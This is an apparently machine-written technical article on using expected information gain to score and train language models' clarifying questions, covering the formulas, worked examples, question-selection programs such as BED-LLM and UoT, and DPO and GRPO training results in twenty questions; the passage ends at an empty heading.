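# Expected information gain as a training reward for informative questions

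## How the information in a question is measured

Expected information gain (EIG) is how much the answer to a question should, on average, reduce uncertainty about something unknown. The measure dates from the 1950s and comes from statistics, where it helps researchers choose which experiment to run. Since 2024, researchers have also used it, or close substitutes, to train large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, to ask better questions. The training has covered guessing games, conversations to learn what a person likes, and tasks that a user has described incompletely.

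Incomplete descriptions are common. Suppose a manager tells an AI assistant to summarize the Q1 sales figures at a company whose financial year starts in October. "Q1" may mean October to December or January to March. The assistant can pick one meaning and start work, or it can ask. Asking whether the manager means the financial or the calendar quarter would settle the matter, but asking the manager to say more about the task may well not. The assistant therefore needs to be able to choose a good question and to decide whether to ask one at all.

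The example is close to a real one. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) covers 300 sessions in which models worked on seven tasks from TheAgentCompany, a simulated workplace, and asked questions when they chose to. GPT-5.2 tended to ask pointed questions, including one about this choice between a financial and a calendar first quarter. It asked 1.71 times on average in the sessions where it asked anything. Claude usually asked once, and its questions were broader, such as what format the output should take, but it got better results. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence about the questions themselves.

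The literature review of *AgentAbstain* (2026), a paper on whether AI agents recognize when not to act, cites stronger evidence that a model can have one of the two abilities without the other. On the CLAMBER benchmark, models that had noticed an ambiguity still struggled to ask a good question about it. On ClarifyMT-Bench, ten language models asked too seldom, and the shortfall grew as the dialogue went on. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, call knowing when to ask and knowing how to ask "two coupled skills". In their experiments, prompting alone produced models that either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information.

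### Uncertainty before and after an answer

EIG scores the question. To compute it, one needs a list of the possibilities, the hypothesis set (papers also call it a candidate, belief or contrastive set), and a probability for each entry. These probabilities form the prior, the belief that the questioner, the language model that asks the questions, holds before the answer arrives. Entropy, which Claude Shannon introduced in 1948, expresses in one number how spread out the belief is:

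H(θ) = −Σ p(θ) log₂ p(θ)

Here θ is the unknown, and the sum runs over the hypothesis set. Entropy is zero when one option is certain and log₂ n when n options are equally likely. Base-2 logarithms give entropy in bits, and cutting eight equally likely options to four takes one bit of information. Machine-learning papers often use natural logarithms, which give nats; one nat is about 1.44 bits.

The other ingredient is the likelihood, p(y | θ, x): the probability of getting answer y to question x if hypothesis θ is true. Bayes' theorem combines prior and likelihood into the posterior, the belief after the answer:

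p(θ | y, x) = p(θ) p(y | θ, x) / p(y | x)

The denominator is the overall probability of that answer, averaged over the hypotheses. Once the answer is known, the change from prior to posterior is the realized information gain. Before then, the expected information gain (EIG) is the average gain over all possible answers, weighted by their probabilities.

The idea goes back to *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (Lindley, 1956), which applied Shannon's theory of communication to experiments whose object was "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". That restriction still matters for AI assistants, because their users mostly want a decision or a finished piece of work.

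There are two ways to write the quantity, and Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, a review of the statistical field that grew out of this work, give both:

EIG(x) = H(θ) − average over answers of H(θ | y, x)

EIG(x) = H(y | x) − average over hypotheses of H(y | θ, x)

The upper line is the expected fall in uncertainty about the hypothesis. The lower line is the uncertainty about the answer, minus the uncertainty that would remain if one already knew the hypothesis. The two lines are equal because Bayes' theorem makes p(θ | y, x) / p(θ) equal to p(y | θ, x) / p(y | x), and the EIG is the average logarithm of this ratio.

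In practice, people mostly compute the lower line. With yes-or-no answers, it requires only the probability of a "yes" under each hypothesis, not a separate posterior for each answer. In *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*, Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues (2026) have the model list plausible targets, obtain the probability of each answer for each target, and then calculate the two entropies from those probabilities. Free-text answers are much harder because one can't go through every possible reply and has to estimate one average inside another.

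The subtraction in the lower line also prevents a question from getting a high EIG just because its answer is hard to predict. Suppose someone asks "Is it cute?" about an unknown animal, and people would say yes or no with equal probability whatever the animal is. The answer has one bit of uncertainty, and knowing the animal doesn't reduce it, so the EIG is one bit minus one bit, or zero.

### Eight objects

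In twenty questions, one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. If there are eight equally likely objects, the starting uncertainty is log₂ 8 = 3 bits.

A question that is true of four objects and false of the other four leaves four equally likely candidates whatever the answer, so entropy falls from 3 bits to 2, a gain of exactly 1 bit. A question that picks out a single object, such as "Is it the teapot?", usually gains less. One time in eight the answer is yes and the game ends, a gain of 3 bits. Seven times in eight the answer is no, seven candidates remain, and entropy falls only to 2.81 bits, a gain of 0.19. The expected gain is therefore 1/8 × 3 + 7/8 × 0.19, or 0.54 bits. The other form of the formula gives the same result. If answers are always correct, the object determines the answer, so the EIG equals the entropy of an answer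 that is "yes" one time in eight, which is also 0.54 bits.

The examples so far assume that every answer is correct. But people misread questions, and so does a simulated user, a language model that knows the hidden object and answers in a person's place during training. Suppose each answer is right 90% of the time. Even if the questioner knew the object, 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the answer would remain. Subtracting this reduces the information gain of the four-four split from 1 bit to 0.53. MacKay (2003) uses the same error rate in his information theory textbook, in an example about a disk drive that flips one stored bit in ten.

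| How the question divides the eight objects | EIG, answers always right | EIG, answers right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 1.00 bit | 0.53 bits |
| 3 and 5 | 0.95 bits | 0.50 bits |
| 2 and 6 | 0.81 bits | 0.41 bits |
| 1 and 7 | 0.54 bits | 0.25 bits |

A slightly uneven split loses almost no information, so a model in training does not have to find the perfect question. Noise loses much more. Three questions identify the object if the answers are reliable, but five noisy questions at 0.53 bits each supply at most 2.7 of the 3 bits needed. Asking the same four-four question a second time adds only 0.21 bits, compared with 0.53 for a new question that splits both halves evenly. Even the 0.21 assumes that the second answer errs independently of the first, and a simulated user that has misunderstood a question may well misunderstand it again.

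The gain from a single answer can differ greatly from the average. Suppose the questioner is 90% sure that the object is the teapot and spreads the remaining 10% evenly over the other seven objects, so the entropy is 0.75 bits. It asks whether the object is the teapot, and the answer is no. The seven remaining objects are now equally likely, and the entropy has risen to 2.81 bits. The realized gain, measured as the fall in entropy, is minus 2.06 bits, even though the question was a good one. Researchers who know the right answer, as they do in a training game, can instead score the rise in the probability of that answer. The true object's probability has risen from about 1.4% to 14%, a tenfold increase, or 3.3 bits on a logarithmic scale. The two scores have opposite signs for this answer, but both average to the same EIG of 0.47 bits. A reward based on realized gain is therefore right on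 average but noisy from one question to the next.

All of these figures assume that the real object is one of the eight listed. If it is a ninth, the four-four split still scores 1 bit, and three correct answers may leave the questioner certain of the wrong object. Rainforth and colleagues caution that the method works only as well as its model matches reality, and that rules of thumb can do better where nobody can build an accurate model.

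EIG also does not determine whether a question is worth asking. It is never negative, and any question whose answer bears on the unknown scores above zero. An assistant that is 97% sure its manager means the calendar quarter would still gain 0.19 bits by checking. Whether to interrupt the manager depends on the value of information, which is the expected improvement in the final decision, and on how disruptive the interruption would be.

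### Gains over a whole dialogue

After each answer, the posterior becomes the prior for the next question. Rainforth and colleagues show that the expected gains of successive questions then add up exactly to the expected gain of the whole dialogue. In the eight-object game, three questions that each halve the remaining objects gain 1 bit each, or 3 bits in total. A questioner that names the objects one at a time also gains 3 bits in total, but it needs 4.4 questions on average instead of 3. Because the gains add up, researchers can reward each question separately and still reward the dialogue as a whole.

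Asking the best next question at every turn does not always produce the best dialogue. A questioner is myopic if it considers only what the next answer will reveal and not what that answer makes possible later. In the eight-object game with a free choice of yes-or-no questions, a myopic questioner still does as well as possible, since no plan can beat three halvings. A myopic questioner can do worse when one question makes a later one more informative. Suppose the objects are numbered from 1 to 8, and someone has written down the target's number in code by shifting it along the list by a secret amount, wrapping from 8 back to 1, with every shift equally likely. The questioner has two turns, and besides the usual yes-or-no questions it may ask for the shift or for the coded number. Either of these alone reveals nothing about the object, so each has an EIG of zero. A myopic questioner therefore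 picks a four-four split, then a two-two split, and finishes with 2 bits. A questioner that looks ahead asks for the shift and then the coded number, and finishes with all 3 bits.

Real conversations have milder versions of this, where a dull question about context makes the next one useful. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (Kriz, Berthon and colleagues, 2026) found a large advantage for lookahead on a task designed to need it and a smaller one in open-ended questioning. The exact remedy is to choose questions for the total gain over the dialogue, but that requires considering every possible later question and answer, and the computation grows quickly.

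### From a score to a trained model

A score for questions changes a language model only when a training method uses it, and most work on this subject uses one of two methods.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, learns from pairs of outputs to the same prompt, one marked better and one marked worse. In the original setting people did the marking. For questions, the EIG can do it: one takes a dialogue so far, samples several possible next questions from the model, computes the EIG of each, and pairs a high scorer with a low scorer. Training then minimizes

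−log σ( β [ log π(a)/π₀(a) − log π(b)/π₀(b) ] )

where a is the better question and b the worse, π(a) is the probability that the model in training gives to a, π₀(a) is the probability that a frozen copy of the starting model gives to it, σ is the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how firmly training ties the model to its starting point. Each step makes a more probable and b less, and the push is strongest on pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round. The method needs no fresh samples from the model during training, which keeps it cheap and stable. The price is that only the order of the two scores survives: a pair with EIGs of 1.00 and 0.95 counts the same as a pair with 1.00 and 0.54, unless the researchers filter out the close calls. Hartmann and colleagues add the objection that a fixed collection of pairs reflects the questions the model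 asked before training, and cannot keep up as its questions change.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning. At each step, the current model produces a group of outputs for the same prompt, 64 in the original work, and each output receives a numerical reward. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. For example, four sampled questions with the noise-free EIGs in the table above would get adjusted scores of roughly 1.0, 0.7, −0.1 and −1.6. Training makes outputs with positive scores more probable and those with negative scores less so, with a cap on the size of each step and a penalty for straying from a reference model. Older methods train a second network, often as large as the first, to predict the reward,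 but GRPO uses the group average instead. The drawback is that the scores are only relative. Training reinforces the best question in a group even if all of them are poor, and the model learns nothing from a group of identical questions. This is partly why people who use GRPO often draw far more samples per prompt than they would with other methods, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains.

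Instead of training a model on the EIG, one could compute the EIG of several candidate questions at every turn and ask the one that scores highest. This is slow because the posterior depends on everything the user has said so far and can't be computed in advance. With 10 candidate questions and 20 hypotheses, each turn takes 200 estimates of an answer's probability, and a game of 20 turns takes 4,000, not counting the work of generating the hypotheses. Kriz and colleagues found that BED-LLM, which does these calculations during play, took 2,376 seconds per game, compared with 38.9 seconds for a model they had trained on EIG beforehand.

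Amortizing a large computation means doing it during training so that the trained model doesn't have to do it in use. The training time can be recovered quickly. By the timings of Kriz and colleagues, their 250 training steps of 47.3 seconds each took about as long as five games with BED-LLM, not counting the preparation of the training games. The reward can also come from a larger or better-informed model than the one being trained, because that model isn't needed after training. In addition, the EIG scores each question separately, whereas a win or loss gives a single score, at the end of the game, for all the questions in it.

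Amortizing also makes it harder to see why a system asked a question. A system that computes the EIG at every turn keeps an explicit list of hypotheses with probabilities, which a developer can inspect. A model trained on the EIG doesn't compute it when choosing a question. Some such models produce only the question, while the one that Kriz and colleagues trained first writes out its reasoning, which a developer can read. Researchers therefore have to test whether the model still asks good questions on subjects unlike those in its training.

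## Choosing each question by information gain while the model runs

Before researchers trained models on EIG, they used it to choose questions during the conversation. These earlier methods leave the language model unchanged and use a separate program to score candidate questions at every turn. Most later training methods try to get equally good questions without this program, and some estimate EIG in the same way as the earlier methods.

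### One turn of BED-LLM

Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, worked out the most careful version of this approach. In twenty questions, the program starts each turn by building the hypothesis set. It gives the model the questions and answers so far and prompts it for a varied list of things that fit all of them. For each item, the model then estimates how probable every earlier answer would be if that item were the target, and the program deletes the item if any estimate is below 0.2. Items from the previous turn stay on the list if they also fit the latest answer. The program repeats the process up to three times to try to reach at least 15 items, then gives every item the same probability.

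Next, the model is given the list and writes 15 candidate questions that should split it into roughly balanced parts. For each of the 225 pairs of question and item, the program obtains the probability the model gives each possible answer. A question's estimated EIG is the entropy of the average of its 15 answer distributions, minus the average of their entropies. The program asks the highest-scoring question, records the answer and starts again. When only one item is left, or a direct guess scores highest, it asks "Is it …?"

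The paper illustrates the calculation with a game about a famous man born in the 20th century. The answer to "Is this person European?" has 0.97 bits of uncertainty, and 0.17 bits would remain even if one knew who he was, so the EIG is 0.80 bits. Asking whether he prefers thrash metal to death metal has an EIG of 0.01 bits, because 0.88 of the answer's 0.89 bits of uncertainty would remain.

The checking is necessary because a model's raw guesses are poor. After two answers, one of which established that the target was male, GPT-4o-mini still proposed Angela Davis and Rosa Parks. In another test, the researchers drew 200 separate guesses about a celebrity, and the model kept returning the same few names, often Vincent van Gogh. BED-LLM therefore prompts the model for a single list of hypotheses and ignores the probabilities the model assigns to them.

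BED-LLM relies on the model's probabilities for the answers to a question. An alternative is to imagine each answer and ask the model how probable each person would then be. The BED-LLM paper argues that a model's probabilities are more trustworthy over a few possible answers than over an enormous space of names, and its tests support this. The alternative had much lower success rates and took over 41 hours on 100 games that BED-LLM finished in two and a half hours.

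### How much better the questions are

Choudhury and colleagues tested six models on 100 animals, 100 celebrities and 100 miscellaneous things, such as professions and mythical creatures. The questioner knew only the category. A second language model knew the target and answered each question without seeing the rest of the game. The table gives the percentage of targets identified within 20 questions using plain prompting, Split and BED-LLM, in that order. Split is a rule that picks the question that divides the hypotheses most evenly.

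| Questioner | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 44 / 78 / 88 | 30 / 53 / 72 | 26 / 38 / 49 |
| GPT-4o | 45 / 83 / 93 | 45 / 63 / 86 | 34 / 40 / 64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 / 49 / 63 | 10 / 35 / 58 | 10 / 12 / 26 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 40 / 65 / 79 | 33 / 43 / 55 | 34 / 46 / 55 |
| Mistral-Large | 33 / 85 / 95 | 19 / 63 / 91 | 26 / 51 / 58 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 45 / 87 / 95 | 32 / 56 / 84 | 32 / 51 / 62 |

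Each success rate is based on 100 games and has a standard error of up to 5 points, but BED-LLM came first in all 18 comparisons. On average across the comparisons, plain prompting succeeded in 30% of games, Split in 55% and BED-LLM in 71%. All of these models are now old, and a current model would probably start from a higher baseline.

The researchers also removed parts of the method one at a time. When they stopped checking the list of possibilities against earlier answers, the average fell to 27%, slightly worse than with no EIG calculation at all. Without the subtraction, the program picked the question with the least predictable answer, and the average was 58%. When the model used its own judgment to choose the most informative of the same candidate questions, it reached 39%, about the same as when it wrote out its reasoning before each question. Much of the benefit therefore comes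 from keeping an accurate list of what is still possible. This also matters for training, because a reward computed from an inaccurate list would teach the model to ask the wrong questions.

The subtraction matters more when answers are a matter of taste. In a second experiment, the questioner asked each of 200 simulated users, whose profiles were built from real ratings, five multiple-choice questions about their taste in films, and then recommended ten films. BED-LLM's recommendations scored higher than those from plain prompting. Choosing the question with the least predictable answer brought no improvement, since that rule can favour a question unrelated to films, such as the paper's example about ice cream. BED-LLM's margin was smaller than in twenty questions, and the scores came from the language model that played the user.

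### Even splits and unclear tasks

EIG reduces to the Split rule when every hypothesis determines the answer, and Split represents most of the earlier work. *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (Kobalczyk, Astorga et al., 2025) applied this rule to unclear instructions, where the hypotheses are possible solutions to the user's task.

A problem statement contains requirements, such as what a program should do and which tests it must pass. The method defines a task as ambiguous if the user would reject some of the solutions that meet the stated requirements. Each answer from the user adds a requirement and shrinks the set of solutions that meet the requirements. Because nobody knows how the user's preferences are distributed, the method treats all the solutions in this set as equally likely. For a fixed number of possible answers, the best question is then the one that divides the solutions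 most evenly.

Suppose someone asks for a function that removes duplicates from a list, and the model writes eight versions. Four keep the original order and four sort the result, while two of the eight ignore capitalization. As with the eight objects, asking about the order gains 1 bit, and asking about capitalization gains 0.81 bits.

The program needs only a sample of solutions and a few candidate questions, and it picks the question that divides the sample best. Models should be better at writing solutions than clarifying questions, because their training text contains far more solutions. It is therefore easier to have the model solve the problem several times and see where the solutions differ than to ask it directly what is unclear. In tests on the game twenty questions and on code generation, Kobalczyk and colleagues found that choosing questions this way worked better than having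 the model reason only about the questions.

A question with more possible answers can gain more information, up to log₂ n bits for n equally likely answers. If EIG were the only criterion, the best question would list every solution and ask the user to choose, which is hardly a clarifying question. The paper therefore favours questions with few answers, and its score is the EIG minus a penalty for obtaining the answer.

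The definition also separates an ambiguous task from an uncertain model. A model may write eight different programs because the request allows all eight, or because the problem is hard and some of the programs are wrong. In the second case, a question can still have a high EIG even though the user has already specified everything needed. Kobalczyk and colleagues found that asking it may still improve the solution, but it is unnecessary from the user's point of view.

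### Looking several questions ahead

BED-LLM and Active Task Disambiguation are both myopic. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty of Thoughts*, had already tried planning further. Their program (UoT) asks the model for several questions, imagines a "yes" and a "no" to each, and has the model sort the remaining possibilities into those that fit each answer. It then generates follow-up questions for both branches and repeats the process, up to three levels deep. Each split earns a reward:

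reward = entropy of the split / (1 + |p(yes) − p(no)| / λ)

The denominator further lowers the reward for uneven splits. With λ set to 1, a 4–4 split gets a reward of 1, but a 2–6 split gets 0.54 instead of the 0.81 that entropy alone would give. The program adds up the rewards along each branch, weights them by the probability of the answers, averages over the follow-up questions, and asks the candidate first question with the highest total.

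The tests covered the game of twenty questions, medical diagnosis and technical troubleshooting, with GPT-4 playing the person who answers. UoT raised the success rate over plain prompting by an average of 38.1% across five models. This is a relative increase, so the gains in percentage points are smaller. The table shows the success rates with GPT-4 as the questioner. In half of the runs, the researchers gave the model the complete list of possibilities at the start.

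| Task | Possibilities | Plain, no list | UoT, no list | Plain, with list | UoT, with list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common objects | 111 | 48.6% | 55.3% | 50.5% | 71.2% |
| Things | 1,854 | 16.5% | 28.0% | 30.5% | 37.5% |
| Diagnosis (DX) | 5 | 44.2% | 49.1% | 91.3% | 97.0% |
| Diagnosis (MedDG) | 15 | 45.7% | 67.4% | 72.3% | 88.0% |
| Troubleshooting (FloDial) | 153 | 38.4% | 43.5% | 43.7% | 67.3% |

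UoT added 14.5 points on average over plain prompting when the model had the list of possible answers, and 10 when it didn't. The list helped more than the planning, adding 19 points to plain prompting and 23.5 to UoT. On the DX diagnosis task, a model that knew the five diseases and asked questions without planning did almost twice as well as one that planned its questions without knowing the diseases.

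Hu and colleagues also report that planning a single step was already effective, as expected from the eight-object game. Planning to full depth takes a lot of computation. A pruned version of UoT, which followed fewer branches and used about half the tokens, identified 62.2% of the common objects, compared with 71.2% for the full version.

Chopra and Shah (2025), in *Feedback-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Information Seeking in Goal-Oriented Conversations*, reduce the computation in a different way. Monte Carlo tree search repeatedly follows one path through the tree instead of expanding every branch. It prefers questions that have scored well or rarely been tried, plays out a few random steps from there, and updates the scores along the path. Their program also keeps one tree for a whole set of cases, so questions generated for one patient are available for the next. When a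 conversation succeeds, the questions that led to the diagnosis get a bonus in similar cases. The researchers report 12% higher success than the previous best method, with about a tenth of the model calls for planning. The saved tree lets later conversations reuse earlier work, as training would in part, but it is only useful for the set of diseases or faults it was built for.

### When an answer doesn't rule anything out

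UoT deletes every possibility that doesn't fit an answer. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, noting that a patient without a fever may still have COVID-19. BED-LLM's threshold of 0.2 keeps more doubtful possibilities, but it still deletes some. Because the program checks each new list against the whole conversation, a single wrong answer can exclude the true target for the rest of the game. If each answer had a 10% chance of being wrong, 65% of ten-question games would include at least one wrong answer.

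*CA-BED* (Arnould, Aziz and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, updates probabilities instead. It has the model estimate the probability of each answer under each hypothesis, then moves each estimate part of the way towards an uninformative baseline in case the model is overconfident. It uses these adjusted estimates to update the belief with Bayes' theorem, so an unexpected answer makes a hypothesis less likely and a later answer can restore it. The program looks two questions ahead and, unlike UoT, scores each branch by its best follow-up question rather than the average one, so that a branch doesn't score lower because the model also proposed bad follow-ups. It stops when one hypothesis reaches 80% probability.

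The researchers used DeepSeek-V3.2 as both questioner and answerer. On the 111 common objects from the UoT tests, CA-BED succeeded in 82.9% of games, compared with 57.7% for plain prompting and 60.4% for their own version of UoT. On 100 murder mysteries with five suspects each, where a random accusation would be right 20% of the time, the success rates were 46.0%, 27.6% and 29.0%, respectively. However, CA-BED asked more questions on the common objects, with 12.8 per game compared with 7.2 for UoT.

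In a further test, the researchers gave UoT the same softened probabilities and stopping rule as CA-BED and changed nothing else. On the common objects, UoT's success rate rose from 60.4% to 90.1%, which is above CA-BED's, though the confidence intervals overlap. It also used the same number of questions as CA-BED. So in the guessing game, the whole gain over UoT seems to come from not deleting hypotheses too early. On the murder mysteries, where the evidence is more ambiguous, softened UoT reached only 33.0%. CA-BED still scored higher, but the intervals overlap there too.

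CA-BED's softened updates assume that answers are independent of each other once the true hypothesis is known, so they would count two replies that stem from the same misunderstanding as two pieces of evidence.

### Where the estimate fails

All of these methods compute EIG from the model's own guesses, so the result is only as good as the guesses. The first danger is that the true answer isn't among them. Choudhury and colleagues tested whether a short list of guesses is enough by estimating the EIG of five questions at one point in a game, with lists of up to 85 people. The ranking of the questions had settled by the time the list held 10. This suggests that a small sample is enough, but it comes from a single game, and a larger sample from the same model would miss the same people. The UoT results without the list show how much performance can suffer when the true answer is missing. A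 program that regenerates its list at every turn, as BED-LLM does, has a chance to add the true answer later, but one that starts from a fixed list does not.

The probabilities of the answers can also be wrong. *Asking More Informative Questions for Grounded Retrieval* (Keh, Chiu and Fried, 2023) describes a program that had to find out which of ten pictures another player had in mind. GPT-4 wrote candidate questions from the captions, and a separate model that answers questions about images estimated how a person would reply for each picture. Earlier systems had asked only yes-or-no questions. When this program was allowed to ask open questions such as "What is the dog eating?", the answering model gave confident replies even for pictures without a dog. Because those replies differed from picture to picture, a question that made no sense for most of the pictures could look very informative.

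To address this, they had the program first check each picture for a dog and give less weight to the pictures without one. They also let the other player reply "No Answer". In 80 simulated games with ten similar pictures, yes-or-no questions identified the right picture 69% of the time, in an average of 3.6 questions. Open questions reached 81% in 2.7 questions without the check and 83% in 2.5 with it. In the easy games, with ten unrelated pictures, the check made the results slightly worse. Most of the benefit therefore came from asking open questions, and the check helped a little with similar pictures.

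Keh and colleagues also ran the games with people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Open questions with the check led to the right answer in 83% of the easy games and 73% of the hard ones, each about ten points lower than in the simulated games. Accuracy with yes-or-no questions fell by at most five points. Each figure comes from 40 games, so these differences are rough, but they fit the expectation that a model predicts people's answers less well when they can answer more freely.

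This should make one cautious about the guessing-game results, in which a language model gave all the answers. When the same model asks and answers the questions, the estimated probabilities describe the system that will reply. Choudhury and colleagues tried different models in the two roles and found that BED-LLM kept its advantage. That is useful evidence, but two language models probably resemble each other more than either resembles a person who is distracted or unsure of the answer.

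Researchers disagree on how to get probabilities from a model. BED-LLM uses the model's internal next-word probabilities where it can. Arnould and colleagues argue that recent chat models either don't expose these probabilities or push them close to 0 and 1, so they ask the model to write out a probability instead. If a model gives every answer a probability of 0 or 1, the subtracted term in the EIG vanishes and the method reduces to Split.

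The remaining problem is computing time. Kobalczyk and colleagues follow the convention in experimental design of assuming that choosing an experiment takes almost no resources compared with running it. This is reasonable for a clinical trial, but in a chat the user waits while the program chooses. On the 100 animals with Qwen2.5-72B, BED-LLM took 2 hours and 29 minutes, 5.6 times as long as the 26 minutes for plain prompting. That is 89 seconds per game, far less than the 2,376 seconds that Kriz and colleagues measured for the same method, so the delay depends heavily on the hardware and on how many calculations run at once. Looking more steps ahead takes much more computation. With three candidate questions and two possible answers at each step, CA-BED's two-step plan has 36 branches, and a third step would make 216. The program can store and reuse its answer probabilities, because they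 don't depend on the conversation so far, but it still has to generate new questions for each branch.

The extra computation doesn't always improve results. Hartmann and colleagues estimate that BED-LLM takes more than 25 times as much computation as their trained model. They found that BED-LLM with a 14-billion-parameter questioner identified fewer animals than the same questioner did on its own.

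## Training on pairs of good and poor questions in twenty questions

Mazzaccara, Testoni and Bernardi (2024), in *Learning to Ask Informative Questions*, made an early attempt to use the EIG calculation in training rather than during play. They used it to label questions as good or poor and trained a model on the labels. An earlier study of how ChatGPT played twenty questions had found the mistakes that training would need to correct.

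### How ChatGPT played

Bertolazzi, Mazzaccara and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT's Information Seeking Strategy*, had GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, play 90 games of twenty questions. In each game, the model saw a list of eight objects and had to identify which one was the target. Four objects came from one category, such as fruit, and four from another, such as weapons. Another copy of the model knew the target and answered yes or no.

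The game ends only when the player names the object. On average, a player needs 3.5 questions if it halves the list each time and 4.5 if it names the objects one by one (the researchers approximate this as 4). ChatGPT needed 7.24. This figure understates how poorly ChatGPT did, because it covers only games that the answering copy declared won, and 12% of those declarations were wrong. In one game, the answering copy accepted "scarf" when the target was socks.

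Psychologists have used this game since the 1960s to study how children learn to search. They distinguish constraint-seeking questions, which ask about a feature that several objects may share ("Does it have four legs?"), from hypothesis-scanning questions, which name a single object ("Is it a dog?"). Children rely more on constraint-seeking questions as they get older. ChatGPT's play resembled an adult's by this measure, since 74% of its questions were about features and it mostly guessed single objects near the end.

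Many of the feature questions were useless, though. ChatGPT's opening question was nearly as informative as a perfect split, but 39% of its second questions had an EIG of zero. In 57% of games, it kept asking questions after only one object fit the answers, as preschool children also do.

The likely cause is that ChatGPT lost track of which objects were left. When Bertolazzi and colleagues told it to write out the remaining candidates before each question, the average game fell to 6.4 questions, and the share of questions that referred to objects already ruled out fell from 13.5% to 8.4%. Even with this prompt, ChatGPT needed far more questions than a player who names the objects in turn.

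### Making 55,000 pairs

Mazzaccara and colleagues used Llama 2-Chat 7B, an open model from Meta, to both ask and answer the questions. They set up 10,000 games, each with eight objects from two categories, with 66 different objects across all the games. At each turn the model wrote a question, then answered it once with each remaining object as the target. The answers showed how the question split the objects, which determined its EIG. The model kept writing questions until one divided the remaining objects exactly in half. That question and its answer then joined the dialogue, and the game continued with four objects and later with two.

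The researchers paired perfect questions, worth 1 bit, with rejected ones worth less than 0.8 bits, which gave 55,000 pairs for DPO. With eight objects left, a 2–6 split scores 0.81 bits, so a question counts as poor only if it separates one object from the rest or doesn't separate any. With four left, a 1–3 split also scores 0.81, so only a question that gains no information counts as poor. The pairs therefore never match a good question with a slightly worse one. After the opening turn, they contrast useful questions with wasted ones, which were ChatGPT's main fault.

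The labels may contain mistakes. Mazzaccara and colleagues assumed, after inspecting the dialogues, that Llama 2 answered accurately. In the ChatGPT study, GPT-3.5 Turbo did the same labelling task and was correct on 83% of a sample of 180 questions. At that rate, with independent errors, all eight labels would be correct for only 23% of opening questions. Some of the "perfect" questions therefore probably split the candidates unevenly. DPO can tolerate such errors as long as the preferred question is actually better in most pairs.

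Generating the games took about four days on a single consumer graphics card, and training took another 12 hours. All the pairs came from the untrained model, whereas later methods, such as the one in *Aligning Medical Conversational AI through Online Reinforcement Learning with Information-Theoretic Rewards* (2026), sample new questions during training.

### Results on five test sets

In testing, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered the questions instead of Llama 2. A game counted as a success if the questioner named the target within 20 questions on its first attempt. The question counts and EIG are averages over successful games only. The table shows each figure before and after DPO.

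| Test set | Objects on the list | Success | Questions | EIG (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New objects, familiar categories | 8 | 56.7% → 68.9% | 7.1 → 5.2 | 0.34 → 0.45 |
| Everyday things | 8 | 51.1% → 61.1% | 7.5 → 5.2 | 0.29 → 0.40 |
| Celebrities | 8 | 71.1% → 72.2% | 7.6 → 5.1 | 0.35 → 0.47 |
| New objects, familiar categories | 16 | 44.4% → 51.1% | 9.5 → 6.3 | 0.31 → 0.38 |
| BigBench, concrete and abstract | 29 | 17.2% → 31.0% | 8.8 → 8.1 | 0.31 → 0.28 |

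The first four sets have 90 games each, so even the rise from 56.7% to 68.9% is less than two standard errors. Across all five sets, the trained model won 237 of 389 games and the untrained model won 206, so the improvement is probably real but modest. The evidence that training shortened the games is stronger, because the drop in the number of questions was statistically significant on each of the four larger sets.

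Training improved the model's questions most after a "no" answer. In one game the list held four birds and four mammals, and the target was a fox. Both versions of the model began by asking whether it was a bird. The untrained model then asked whether it was a mammal, which the first answer had already settled. The trained model asked whether it was a large hoofed animal, which separated the elk and the buffalo from the fox and the hamster. On the eight-object lists with familiar categories, the average EIG of questions asked after a "no" rose from 0.21 to 0.33 bits, while after a "yes" it barely changed. About 60% of the trained model's follow-up questions on these lists still gained no information.

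On the same lists, the share of constraint-seeking questions fell from 53% to 40% after training, which would look like a step backwards in a child. Games were also shorter, so the model went from roughly 3.7 of these feature questions per game to 2.1, with about three single guesses in both cases. It had mostly dropped feature questions that it didn't need, and those it still asked averaged 0.62 bits, up from 0.42.

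### Why imitating good questions made the model worse

The researchers also tried ordinary fine-tuning, training the model to reproduce only example dialogues in which every question was a perfect split. On the three eight-object sets, the fine-tuned model's successful games were shorter than the untrained model's, but it succeeded less often. The success rate fell from 56.7% to 46.6% on new objects, from 51.1% to 42.2% on everyday things and from 71.1% to 46.7% on celebrities.

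Mazzaccara and colleagues give no reason for the drop, but the way they chose the final model may have contributed. They tested the model after every 1,000 training dialogues and kept the version that asked the fewest questions per dialogue. If that count covered only successful games, as it does in the main results, a version that won a few games quickly and lost the rest would have scored best.

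The fine-tuning examples may also have done harm. In a dialogue of perfect splits, the number of remaining objects is always eight, four, two or one. The examples therefore included no positions with five objects left, or after a wasted question, and in real games the model soon reached such positions. The DPO pairs have the same gap, because they also start from perfect dialogues. But DPO keeps the model close to its starting point, so the model is more likely to retain its original ability to finish a game. Fine-tuning doesn't have this constraint, and its data includes no examples of what to avoid.

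### Higher success with a lower score

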